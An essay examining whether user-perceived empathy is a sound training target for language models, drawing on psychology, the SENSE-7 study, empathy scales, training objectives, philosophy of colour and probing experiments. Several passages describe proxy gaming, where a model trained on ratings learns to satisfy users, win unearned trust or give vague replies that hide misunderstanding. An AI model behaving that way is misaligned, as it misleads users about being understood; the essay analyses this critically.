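# Is behaviourally defined empathy a legitimate target for training language models?

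## What it means to define empathy by the user's experience

Under a behavioural definition of empathy, whether an AI system is empathetic depends on its observable behaviour or on how its users experience it, regardless of what happens inside the system. This definition now has practical importance for the makers of language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys indicating that almost one in four American adults has turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice, as have 13% of adolescents. Some researchers now train models to make such users feel understood. Others would rather optimise something else, because they doubt that a user's feeling can make a system empathetic or fear that a model trained to produce that feeling will learn to manipulate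 people.

### One message, two replies

Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, compared how two voice assistants responded to "I'm feeling anxious". Amazon's Alexa replied "I'm sorry you're going through this", passed on advice that distraction can help, and suggested a break and something to smile about. Microsoft's Cortana replied "Sorry, I'm not able to help with that".

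Most people would call Alexa's reply the more empathetic, but they could mean several things by it. They might mean that something in Alexa registered the speaker's anxiety, shared it or wanted it to stop. Or they might mean that the reply's wording is more empathetic. This is clearly true, because an outside rater can point to an acknowledgement of the feeling in Alexa's reply but not in the other. The empathetic content that a rater finds in the wording is *expressed empathy*.

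*Felt empathy* is the recipient's own sense of being understood and cared about, which is separate from the wording of the reply. Someone waiting for biopsy results might find the suggestion to smile glib, and only that person can report it. Neither the wording nor the recipient's feeling determines whether the reply helped. Cortana's refusal might prompt an anxious person to ring a friend, and Alexa's distraction might delay a visit to a doctor.

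A behavioural definition of empathy sets aside the question about the responder. Its supporters still have to choose among the other three questions, and the version that matters most for training defines empathy by what the user felt.

### Why psychologists disagree

The English word "empathy" dates from 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*. Psychologists now commonly divide empathy into facets, as Luis, Martínez and colleagues (2023) do in their review, *The role of empathy in shared intentionality*. Cognitive empathy means understanding another person's state, affective empathy means sharing it, and motivational empathy means wanting to help. All three belong to the person who empathises, and a person can be weaker in one than in another. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, cite research in which autistic people often appear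 to have weaker cognitive empathy but average affective empathy, while psychopathic people show the opposite pattern. Empathic accuracy, meaning how correctly the responder has grasped what the other person thinks and feels, is a separate measure, because a person can try hard to take a friend's perspective and still get it wrong.

Cuff and colleagues collected 43 definitions of empathy and found that they differed on eight points. For instance, some researchers require the empathiser to feel the same emotion as the other person, and some treat empathy as a stable trait while others treat it as a passing state. Researchers also disagreed about behaviour, which Cuff and colleagues left out of their own definition because a person can empathise without acting, for example when helping would be dangerous. They define empathy as an emotional response similar to the emotion one perceives in someone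 else, together with a recognition that the emotion came from outside oneself. A chatbot without emotions cannot meet that definition, however well it replies.

The disagreement also affects what researchers measure. In *Empathy present and future*, Hall and Schwartz (2019) examined 393 studies published from 2001 to 2013 and another 96 from 2017. They report in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that, almost half the time, a study's definition of empathy did not fully match its measure. They recommend that researchers often replace the word "empathy" with the name of the narrower thing they measured. Psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that "Empathy is not hard to define; it's too easy". Davis and coauthors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two phenomena are the same because they share a name.

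Another SPSP article reports that ordinary people also have little consensus on what empathy means. This complicates any definition that makes users the judges, since two users who give a reply the same score may mean different things by empathy.

### Resonance, expression and reception

Some of these differences look less like rival theories if we treat empathy as a process that unfolds between two people over time. Barrett-Lennard, a psychologist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who developed client-centred therapy, proposed such an account in *The empathy cycle* (1981). The cycle starts when one person attends closely to another who is expressing something. In the resonance phase, the other's experience comes alive in the listener. In the expression phase, the listener shows that understanding through words, tone or gesture. In the reception phase, the other person becomes aware of being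 understood. What that person says next usually gives the listener some clue about whether they felt understood, and the cycle begins again.

Each phase can fail to produce the next. Barrett-Lennard (1993) gave examples from therapy in a later restatement, *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*. A therapist may be closely attuned but stay silent because the client is pressing on anxiously or the hour has run out. A therapist may also find the right words, but the client may hear something else. Barrett-Lennard had warned in the 1981 paper that, because of this "slippage", measures taken at different phases "would at best be moderately associated".

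In the studies that Barrett-Lennard cited in 1993, outside judges' ratings of therapists' empathy usually correlated only weakly with clients' ratings, and sometimes not at all. Therapists' ratings of their own empathy correlated no better with their clients' ratings. Barrett-Lennard thought the questionnaires were unlikely to be the cause, since they had shown high reliability. The studies covered human therapists, so they don't show how large the gaps between ratings would be for chatbots, but they do give a reason to expect gaps.

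The cycle gives some support to a behavioural definition. Barrett-Lennard called felt empathy "received empathy" and expected it to be linked more directly to outcomes than the earlier phases are. *What LLMpathy can tell us about received empathy* applies the same idea to language models. It argues that text from systems without emotions can still make people feel heard, so psychologists should pay more attention to empathy as the recipient perceives it.

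For Barrett-Lennard, however, a person can receive empathy only if the listener has expressed it. A listener who mirrors the other person's words in a concerned manner, but has no inner response, has not expressed empathy. On most accounts of what happens inside language models, their replies would be excluded for the same reason. Measuring reception more carefully will not settle whether the last phase, reception, can count as empathy without the first, the listener's inner response, because that is a dispute about inner states.

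### How SENSE-7 turns empathy into behaviour

In September 2025, a team based mainly at Microsoft Research published a taxonomy of empathy that includes behaviour and leaves out the inner response, the opposite of Cuff and colleagues' choice. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) sorted concepts from existing scales and papers on empathy into affective, cognitive and motivational groups, then rewrote each concept as something a user could observe. They treated the system as a set of inputs and outputs because users cannot see what happens in between. They call it "irrelevant" whether the system has an internal mechanism for emotional resonance, and they define affective empathy as the user's perception that the system has recognised their feelings.

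The taxonomy has seven dimensions. The examples below come from conversations that participants in the team's own study commented on.

| Dimension | What the user judges | Good example | Bad example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Whether the system recognises my feelings | Named the pressure on a user who was struggling to support a family | Apologised to a user overwhelmed by seven tips, then offered three more |
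| Cognitive understanding | Whether it grasps my perspective and goals | Warned that its examples were simplified, which the user took as a sign of thought | Gave general tips to a user who wanted a detailed fitness plan |
| Response appropriateness | Whether it adapts to me and knows when to advise | Acknowledged a user's anxiety before giving advice | Went straight to solutions when a user described trouble with a boss |
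| Prosocial expression | Whether it shows concern and a wish to help | Praised a user's progress and urged them to keep going | Told a user heartbroken over suing a sister that it could not help |
| Interest | Whether it shows curiosity and attention | Requested a list of priorities before summarising them | Listed five solutions to a conflict with a friend without exploring it |
| Contextual understanding | Whether it considers my circumstances | Drew on the whole story to interpret an old friend's behaviour | Gave generic suggestions to a user describing possible depression |
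| Relational continuity | Whether it remembers and uses what I said before | Recalled that a user had shortened a dog's walks | Twice wrote a five-paragraph email when the user wanted a short blurb |

The team recruited employees of a large technology company. For about four weeks, each participant talked with one of four chatbots without knowing which. The systems were GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to attend to the seven dimensions, GPT-3.5 with an added step for tracking the user's intent, and Llama 2. After each conversation, the participant rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good", then rated the conversation as a whole. The final data cover 109 workers and 695 conversations, of which 30.4% concerned personal issues and 43.7% were information tasks such as help with writing. GPT-4 with the empathy instructions received the highest ratings. All four systems are now old, so the ranking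 matters less than the study's data on how people judge.

Those judgements were highly individual. A statistical model that included the chatbot, the topic, the participant's measured traits and the presence of a poor reply explained about 29% of the variation in overall ratings. Allowing for stable differences between participants raised the figure to about 50%. Roughly a fifth of the variation therefore came from differences between people that the team's questionnaires had not captured.

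Participants' comments suggest some reasons for the differences. A reply can evidently seem more or less empathetic to a user for reasons that have little to do with anyone's emotions. One participant marked a reply down for empathy because it contained no videos, although they had never asked for any. The same person typed "simple steps to adopt", received an answer about adopting children, and later explained that the question had been about leadership skills. In the example under cognitive understanding, a stock-sounding disclaimer about "edge cases" persuaded a user that the system was considering the request from several perspectives.

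Conversations in which the participant rated at least one reply "poor" or "very poor" received overall scores about 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjustment for the other factors. Suh and colleagues report a large effect (d = 1.142), meaning a gap of more than one standard deviation. But the same person gave both sets of ratings, one shortly after the other, so general annoyance with a conversation could have lowered both. The study did not test this by inserting bad replies at random.

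Users may also have been rating one thing rather than seven. Scores on the seven dimensions rose and fell together closely, with an internal consistency of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 for whole conversations. The overall empathy score also had correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 with task success, engagement, a positive experience and willingness to use the system again. Suh and colleagues take the consistency as a possible sign of one underlying construct, but note that 8.4% of the replies rated on every dimension received conflicting scores. A sceptic could say that the construct is satisfaction, in which case a model trained on such ratings would learn to satisfy its users while its makers reported the result as empathy.

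The team then gave GPT-4o the definitions and 672 of the conversations and had it predict each user's average rating. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.369 with the real ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. It predicted the exact level 48.7% of the time, but 604 of the 672 conversations fell in the top two levels, and always guessing the most common level would have scored 47%. A newer model might do better, but it still couldn't detect from a transcript a wish for videos that the user never typed.

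### Scales for users and scales for observers

The responder's empathy can be rated by the responder, the recipient or an observer. Most questionnaires for humans ask responders to rate themselves, but a chatbot's self-rating is of little use. When Concannon and Tomalin asked BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, whether it was empathetic, it said it was, but its training may have favoured that answer.

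Concannon and Tomalin prefer to have observers rate empathy, using a scale they adapted from one for rating therapists. An observer reads a conversation and scores each of ten items from 1 to 7. Several observers can rate the same transcript, so researchers can check whether the ratings agree and compare systems, whereas a user rates a conversation that may never occur again in the same form. Concannon and Tomalin added an item on "fallacy avoidance", which penalises implausible claims to personal experience, such as a chatbot's remark that chamomile tea helps it sleep. They had not yet validated the scale when they published it.

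*Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) measures empathy from the user's point of view, partly because earlier research suggested that observers' ratings of empathy tend to be less effective. Thirty experts helped create and vet the items, 324 participants helped narrow them down, and another 396 took part in validation. The final scale has ten statements, some about emotional responsiveness ("The system sympathized with me") and the rest about understanding and trust ("The system understood my needs").

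PETS is the better-tested instrument of the two, though it was developed on 22 prepared audio and video scenarios rather than on people's own conversations. One of its ten items is "I trusted the system", which is also a problem for training because a system can raise its empathy score by gaining users' trust, whether or not it deserves that trust.

User scales can also reintroduce inner states, in the form of users' beliefs about the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used a questionnaire in which participants rated, among other things, how far a chatbot seemed able to be affected by their emotions and to share them. A high score shows that the user has this impression of the chatbot. SENSE-7 mostly avoids this problem by keeping to visible behaviour, but its sample replies for prosocial expression include "I really care about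 your well-being". A user may rate that reply highly because it expresses concern, though an observer may wonder whether it is true.

Many studies use neither kind of validated scale. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a systematic review, found that all but one of the studies it covered relied on unvalidated or custom measures of empathy. Eight studies had raters answer a single question on a five-point scale.

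The choice of rater can reverse a result. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared chatbots that coached people in physical activity. Some participants thought the deliberately unempathetic chatbot expressed the most empathy, although the researchers found far less in it and a language model's scores of the transcripts matched their view. The study still concluded that users benefited from more expressed empathy. Its evidence was correlations with users' reports about themselves and the chatbot, such as their confidence and their intention to follow the advice, which suggests a benefit but does not prove one. The chatbot's wording, the empathy users perceived and the apparent benefit still did not match, which is Barrett-Lennard's slippage with a machine as the listener.

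### From a definition to a training target

A definition starts to shape a model when developers use it to choose examples or to assign scores. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples. The developers start with a model that already assigns a probability to every possible next word, and they collect messages paired with replies they would like it to imitate. For a message *x* and an example reply made up of words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the model's internal parameters, θ, to reduce the loss

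L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Training makes each word of the example more probable, given the message and the words before it. Nothing in the formula refers to empathy. The definition of empathy is applied when someone selects the replies. A developer who follows SENSE-7 might keep those that users rated "good" or better, while one who trusts observers would keep a different set. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* found that the definitions behind empathy datasets, and how well the data matched them, significantly affected how models trained for one empathy task performed on another. Imitation also tends to reproduce whatever the examples have in common. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found that language models consistently use a popular template, with tactics such as paraphrasing the user and validating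 their feelings. One would expect a model to pick up this sort of habit from imitation.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use example replies. Instead, the model writes its own replies, each one is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score is the reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), and the aim is to maximise its average value, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A person can supply the score, but that is slow, so developers often train a separate model to predict people's ratings, or use a simulated user, which is a second language model that plays a person with a profile and goals and whose reactions serve as the reward. PERM, a recent method, bases its reward on Barrett-Lennard's cycle. In reinforcement learning, the reward defines what counts as empathy, and the model can learn to write replies unlike any a human has written if they score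 well.

This freedom makes it important to know what the score stands for. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want, and optimisation can improve the proxy without improving what they want. Microsoft's developers measured the empathy of XiaoIce, a social chatbot, by the length of its conversations and its number of active users. Concannon and Tomalin criticise this approach, pointing out that people may also play a computer game all day and that a chatbot could lengthen its conversations just by asking more questions.

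A predictor of users' ratings is a more sensible proxy, but it can be a loose one, as the SENSE-7 result illustrates. Suppose, for simplicity, that predicted and actual ratings were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.37. Conversations with predicted ratings two standard deviations above average would then have actual ratings only about 0.74 standard deviations above average, on average. Training could widen the gap, because it moves the model towards replies unlike those used to measure the correlation.

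Collecting ratings from real users would remove the error that comes from prediction. Such ratings are close to the target itself for a developer who accepts the behavioural definition, but they are still a proxy for one who wants users to be correctly understood or to be better off afterwards.

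## Whether the definition is coherent

Whether users' ratings are the target or only a proxy depends on whether the behavioural definition makes sense and whether what it describes should be called empathy.

### Reasons to leave inner states out

Nobody can look inside another person to check that concern is there, so people credit their friends with empathy because of what those friends say and do. It can seem unfair to ask more of a machine. Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge whether a machine thinks by its conversation, made a similar point against critics who wanted proof of consciousness. In a passage quoted in *Understanding Sophia?* (Fuchs, 2022), he replied that by this standard the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. In *Artificial Empathy*, Nielsen goes further and argues that how empathy arises matters less than its effect on the recipient, which a test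 modelled on Turing's could measure.

Turing's point, however, is about evidence. A friend's concern may be more than the behaviour that reveals it, even if nobody can observe the rest. Fuchs, who rejects Turing's view, argues that people understand one another on the assumption that they share a form of life, and that a machine does not share it.

A more practical reason for the definition is that people seem to benefit from empathy through what they perceive. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), who had previously disagreed about whether to be for or against empathy, agree in *In praise of empathic AI* that perceiving an expression of empathy can make a person feel validated and understood. They cite research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents than to other people, because they worried less about being judged, and felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding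 in a person. In their own informal tests, ChatGPT kept expressing empathy and did not favour some groups over others.

Some of the best evidence for this premise comes from opponents of empathic AI. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) reviews studies of human clinicians. Patients reveal more of their history when they sense that the doctor is attuned to them. They are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and a major predictor of trust is the perception that the doctor is genuinely worried about worrying news. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they were diagnosed coped better afterwards. In each case the benefit was associated with what the patient perceived. But many of these doctors presumably did care, so the studies can't show that patients would benefit as much from perceiving concern that the doctor didn't feel.

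Inzlicht and colleagues avoid the question of whether AI can have empathy and write of "expressions of empathy" instead. They do not themselves define empathy by the user's experience. Their argument supports measuring how much empathy users feel they receive, and perhaps aiming to increase it, but not the stronger claim that a system is empathetic if users feel it is.

Under this definition, developers also don't have to claim that a machine has feelings. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* calls a reply untruthful if it makes an AI seem to share an experience, because the AI shares none. A developer who reports only that users felt understood makes no such claim. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so critics who also require feeling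 apply a stronger standard than the profession does. The health care definition still requires understanding, though. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) quote a purer version of the behavioural view, an axiom from a 1992 work by McCarthy: "the sole judge of empathy is the receiver".

### A reply that fits anyone

Suppose three women write to a chatbot after their fathers' funerals. The first misses her father. The second hints that she is relieved, and ashamed of it. The third is furious about the will. The chatbot sends all three the same reply: "That sounds so hard. It makes sense that you have a lot on your mind, and you don't have to carry it alone." Each woman feels understood and rates the reply five out of five.

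A stranger who saw only the reply would have a one-in-three chance of guessing which woman had received it, the same as without seeing it. The reply contains no information about what any of the women feels. It gets the highest possible score for felt empathy but shows no empathic accuracy. The example is plausible, given the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in language models' replies.

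A supporter of the definition could accept without contradiction that each woman received empathy, because each felt understood. Ordinary usage also allows for some error. Schaich Borg and Read point out that if someone wrongly believes a friend is sad and tries to comfort them, many accounts would still count this as empathy. But there the comforter's concern makes up for the mistake. The behavioural definition does not require concern, so an inaccurate reply would count as empathy only because of its effect.

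Another defence is that users will notice when the chatbot misunderstands them, but they can do so only if it says something specific. If it asked the second woman what she missed most about her father, she would know that it had misunderstood her. A chatbot that gives only replies that would fit anyone never reveals its misunderstanding, and training on ratings could reward it for this caution.

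The opposite case, in which someone understands a person who doesn't feel understood, is also a problem. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, give the example of a parent whose child doubts that the parent's empathy is genuine, and say that this doubt doesn't cancel the empathy's value. They are defending the prospect of artificial empathy, but their example counts against making the recipient the sole judge.

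### Borrowing the concept

The phrase "what users experience as empathy" contains the word it is supposed to define. If users mean by "empathy" what the definition states, the definition is circular. A system is empathetic if users experience it as empathetic, which means they experience it as something users experience as empathetic, and so on, without ever describing the experience.

If users mean something else by "empathy", such as inner concern, the definition is no longer circular but has a worse problem. It counts a system as empathetic when users believe it is concerned about them. If the system has no concern for them, those beliefs are false, and it qualifies as empathetic because its users are mistaken. Many users may well mean inner concern. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes research in which participants preferred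 human replies most strongly when the replies emphasised emotional sharing and genuine care.

Philosophers who study colour face a similar difficulty. Pettit (2003) observes in *Looks as Powers* that many of them explain being red in terms of looking red, but pay much less attention to what looking red is. On one reading, an object looks red if seeing it produces the belief that it is red, which makes the explanation circular. Avoiding this requires identifying the response without using the disputed word. For empathy, researchers could use a questionnaire to ask users whether they felt less alone or wanted to say more. But a radio can also make people feel less alone, so the further the questions move from "empathy", the less reason there is to call a high score empathy. A compromise is to ask whether the system grasped what the user felt and why. Users can answer that without attributing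 feelings to the system, though they can also get the answer wrong.

### Which user, when, and knowing what

The definition also leaves out who must have the experience. Suh and colleagues found large differences between individuals in how they rated the same systems, so one user may experience a reply as empathetic while another, in a similar situation, finds it hollow. The experience can also change with time or new knowledge. The second of the three women might feel understood on the evening of the funeral but realise a week later that the chatbot had missed what she was saying. She might also feel differently if she learned that the other two women received the same words.

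A supporter can fill the gap by making empathy relative, so that a system is empathetic for a particular user at a particular moment. This is coherent, just as "tasty to me" is. But training needs a score that covers many users, and an average hides the differences that the relative definition was meant to capture. If nine users rate a system 5 and a tenth, whom it has badly misread, rates it 1, the average is 4.6. Six ratings of 5 and four of 4, all from users who did not feel misread, also average 4.6.

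Inzlicht and colleagues support empathic AI, but only if users know what the system is. They call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy one without telling them. They treat this as an ethical rule, separate from any account of what empathy is. But a definition of empathy could include a similar condition, and the philosophy of colour offers a way to do this.

### Red things and a repaired definition

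Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if whether it applies to something is tied to how people would respond to that thing. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the standard example: something is red if, and only if, it would look red under normal conditions. *Are Moral Reasons Response-Dependent?* contrasts the claim that "blue" applies to things that look blue to perceivers with the claim that it applies to things that look blue to them in normal conditions. On the second claim, a white shirt under a blue stage light isn't blue, even if everyone in the audience sees it as blue.

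The conditions have to be specific, because if "normal" meant "whatever conditions make people get the colour right", the definition would be true but empty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes how the philosopher Crispin Wright specified them. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must be attentive, have normal vision and know what the colour word means.

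The original behavioural definition resembles the claim about blue without the conditions, because it accepts whatever a user experiences in whatever state they happen to be in. A repaired version would add them:

*A system is empathetic towards a user in a conversation if, and only if, that user, once informed and on reflection, would still count it as having understood them.*

"Informed" could mean that the user knows the system is an AI, knows roughly how its developers trained it, and has seen what it says to people in different situations. "On reflection" could mean some days later, when the user is calm and has seen the results of the advice. These conditions are somewhat arbitrary, but a researcher could apply them.

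The repaired definition deals with the three women fairly well. Once the second woman sees the other two conversations, she will probably withdraw her judgement that the chatbot understood her, though she may still say its reply was comforting. Asking about understanding also avoids the false belief in inner concern, at least for users who think a machine can understand. A widow who holds that only the bereaved understand bereavement would still say that no machine understood her, and would say the same of most of her friends. The definition now specifies who judges, when and with what knowledge.

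One remaining difficulty, which Wright discussed in connection with colour, is that good conditions for judging something can change it. For example, a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in the dark turns green when someone turns on the light to judge its colour. Similarly, if a woman has confided in a chatbot for a year, telling her how its developers trained it may change the relationship that she is supposed to judge. The problem is smaller for a single conversation, because the transcript stays the same while she thinks about it.

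Such a definition also raises an older puzzle about which of its sides explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the acts pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love the acts because they are pious. The original behavioural definition follows Euthyphro's order of explanation, since the user's feeling of being understood makes the system empathetic. Yet people ordinarily want to say that a patient felt understood *because* the doctor understood her, just as they want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red. Pettit notes that the explanation of the tomato's look is in doubt if redness is only a disposition to look red, although philosophers dispute this.

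The repaired definition moves closer to Socrates's position. The second woman changes her mind because she discovers that the chatbot missed her relief, and it had missed it whether or not she noticed. The more a user has to know before her verdict counts, the more that verdict depends only on whether the system understood her correctly. If she had to know everything the system had and had not understood, her response would add nothing, and the definition would simply be one of empathic accuracy.

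Under the repaired definition, the user is still the judge, which is reasonable because she usually knows best what she was trying to say, and the system still needs no feelings of its own. But the user's feeling in the moment is no longer enough. Ratings collected straight after a reply record that feeling, so they are a proxy for a developer who adopts the repaired definition. The original definition is also coherent once it specifies the user and the moment, but only as a definition of an effect on users, and its makers are wrong when they report that effect as understanding.

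Pettit describes another way to use the comparison, one he developed with Frank Jackson. On this view, "red" refers to whatever physical property makes things look red in good conditions, such as the way a surface reflects light. "Empathetic" would likewise refer to whatever property of a listener makes informed people feel understood. Users' responses would help researchers find that property without being the property itself. However, there might be no single property to find. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson and Pettit accept that such a word can fail to refer to anything if observers don't converge, and the users in Suh and colleagues' study converged only loosely.

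### "Impossible, immoral, or both"

Some critics think no version of the definition could succeed. Montemayor and colleagues argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", at least in the care of patients. In their account, an empathic clinician imagines what this illness feels like to this patient, and resonating with the patient's emotions guides the clinician's attention to what matters. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, but they think that it can only apply general representations and rules to a particular case, and that this isn't the same kind of attention.

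They then consider a substitute they call "empathy*", which is behaviour with the same results as empathy but without the biology. They object that an AI has no intention to help, so it could at best "care" for a patient by accident. This seems wrong as a description of performance. If developers train a system on thousands of cases and it reliably notices when patients are frightened, its success is hardly luck. The objection has more force against a system trained only to raise ratings. Such training rewards making patients feel understood, and where that differs from meeting their needs, the system would meet those needs only by accident.

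Montemayor and colleagues do not require the empathiser to have conscious feelings with a particular quality. They say that the recipient may need such feelings, but that the empathiser needs only to follow the recipient's emotional shifts with the right kind of attention, as an emotional being would. Others require more, such as the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who says in The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* that the empathiser must feel what it is like to have the other person's emotion. An argument that refutes Misselhorn's condition may therefore not refute the one set by Montemayor and colleagues.

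The "immoral" half of Montemayor and colleagues' conclusion covers both patients with dementia, who might believe the empathy is real, and competent patients who know they are talking to a machine. They accept that competent patients could benefit from something like a smart journal that gives feedback on their emotions, but they object to calling it empathy. Health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care, and the label could lower people's expectations of that care. This objection applies to the behavioural definition even when everyone understands the definition correctly, because it keeps the word "empathy".

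In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry (2023) gives two reasons why people stop welcoming an empathetic reply once they learn that an AI wrote it. They can no longer feel that anyone shares their pain or joy, and because the reply took the AI no time or emotional effort, it doesn't show that they in particular matter. Tagesson and Stenseke answer that attitudes can change, and that an AI devoted to one person might come to seem authentic. They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and more willing to hug a member of another group. Tagesson and Stenseke think the people hugged would hardly have valued the empathy less because of that belief. But people who think empathy is unlimited still have limited time and must choose whom to spend it on, so empathy still requires them to give up time.

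Perry has since made the argument about cost more precise. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy tells the recipient something about closeness and future commitment. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, adds that it does so because it conveys effort. Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

odds of commitment after the reply = odds before × P(reply | committed) / P(reply | not committed).

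Suppose you think a new friend is as likely to stand by you as not. A committed friend would stay on the phone half the night with probability 0.6, and an uncommitted one with probability 0.1. If your friend stays on the phone, the odds that they are committed rise from 1:1 to 6:1. A chatbot would stay on the line for anyone, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and you learn nothing about commitment. You may still feel better, and a rating would record that, but only a user who knows how little effort the reply took can judge what it signifies.

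Perry's arguments predict what recipients will say once they know the facts, which is also the test in the repaired definition. But Perry's recipients are looking for care, whereas the repaired definition concerns only understanding. In Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*, Perry says that a chatbot claiming to feel your pain is "just faking it", but accepts that it can express perspective-taking. An informed user might likewise say that the chatbot understood them but didn't care about them.

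*Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) also raises the issue of care, through a comparison with the experience machine. Its ten authors include Perry and all three people who wrote *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, so the two papers aren't independent criticisms. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank believing they were real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that we want some things besides experiences. For example, we want to have a friend, and feeling that we have one isn't a full replacement. If being cared for is like that, felt empathy gives people the experience of being cared for without the care they wanted.

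The analogy with Nozick's experience machine is an objection to the view that only the feeling matters. Under the original definition, the simulated friends in the tank are as empathetic as real ones. It is a weaker objection to Inzlicht and colleagues, who recommend disclosure and ask whether perceived empathy can improve people's lives. Nozick's machine takes over a person's whole life without their knowing it while they are inside, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes can know what it is and still ring a friend afterwards. Refusing to plug in also shows only that people value other things besides experience, and they may still value experience a good deal. Some of their reluctance may come from attachment to the life they already have. The analogy fits better as a chatbot replaces more of a person's other relationships.

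### Different jobs, different requirements

Schaich Borg and Read think it is a mistake to search for one true definition of empathy. They list 17 distinctions, or "fine cuts", among the abilities that researchers have called empathy. These include what the empathiser has to know, whether it has to be right, whether it needs feelings of its own and what effect it must have. They then ask which of these abilities three kinds of medical AI would need.

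| | Question answerer | Care assistant | Care provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers medical questions online so that patients take in the advice and feel able to return | Reminds, guides and reassures elderly, disabled or cognitively impaired people | Gives therapy or long-term treatment in which patients need to feel truly cared for |
| Knowledge of the person's feelings | Useful | Required | Required |
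| Accuracy | Useful | Required | Useful |
| Appropriate emotional response | Can help if mimicked | Can help if mimicked | Required, and must be real |
| A certain effect on the person | Required | Required | Required |

Every column requires an effect on the person, and the behavioural definition gets this right. For the question answerer, that effect may be most of what matters, and the system may only need to detect whether the patient's feelings are positive or negative and word its answer accordingly. A care assistant that guides a disoriented patient home also has to determine whether she has seen the traffic lights and whether she can hear its instructions. If it is wrong, she may be in danger even if she feels understood.

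The requirement for real feelings in the last column follows from how Schaich Borg and Read describe the care provider's job. They leave open whether patients need such feelings to benefit. They also say that researchers do not yet have enough evidence to know which abilities each use requires, so the table is a set of reasoned proposals. Even so, it means developers would have to justify a target for a particular use. Schaich Borg and Read suggest that each product carry something like a nutrition label listing which of the abilities it has and lacks.

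### What happens inside the model

One could also hold that a system understands a user if it represents what the user feels and why, and if that representation shapes its reply, even if the system feels nothing itself. The philosopher John Searle would call this a simulation of understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and argued that neither the man nor a computer running a program understands the language. Daniel Dennett and others replied that the understanding could belong to the whole system. Fuchs, who thinks understanding includes a conscious feeling of recognition, sides with Searle. Someone who accepts Dennett's reply can treat whether a model understands as a question for experiment.

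An experiment of this kind is possible because researchers can record everything a language model computes, which they cannot do with a brain. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) examined Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using 4,000 short descriptions of situations from a public dataset, 400 for each of ten emotions. The model converts each description into long lists of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Bollepally and colleagues recorded these numbers at 29 levels. At each level they trained a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the emotion from the numbers alone, and tested it on descriptions left out of its training.

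The best probe, at layer 11, identified the right emotion 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words in the descriptions, weighted by how distinctive they were, scored 54.6%, so the model's activations added nine percentage points to what vocabulary alone could predict. The activations helped to distinguish "devastated" from "sad" (75.5% against 66.7% for the words alone) but not "afraid" from "terrified" (60.3% against 61.4%).

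Bollepally and colleagues next had the model reply to 200 opening messages and measured its attention, meaning how heavily it weights each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. Within the user's message, the pieces related to the emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as the others. However, the prompt also told the model to rate how emotional the situation was from 1 to 5, and that instruction may have drawn attention to those words.

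Finally, they compared the messages with the replies. For each emotion *e*, they averaged the layer-11 numbers over its descriptions (μₑ) and subtracted the average over all the descriptions (μ). The difference, dₑ = μₑ − μ, is a direction that represents what is distinctive about that emotion. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely each text aligned with that direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. The users' messages averaged 0.239 and the model's replies 0.125. The reply scored lower than the message in 77% of the pairs. Similarity fell most for "furious" and "angry" and rose slightly for "grateful".

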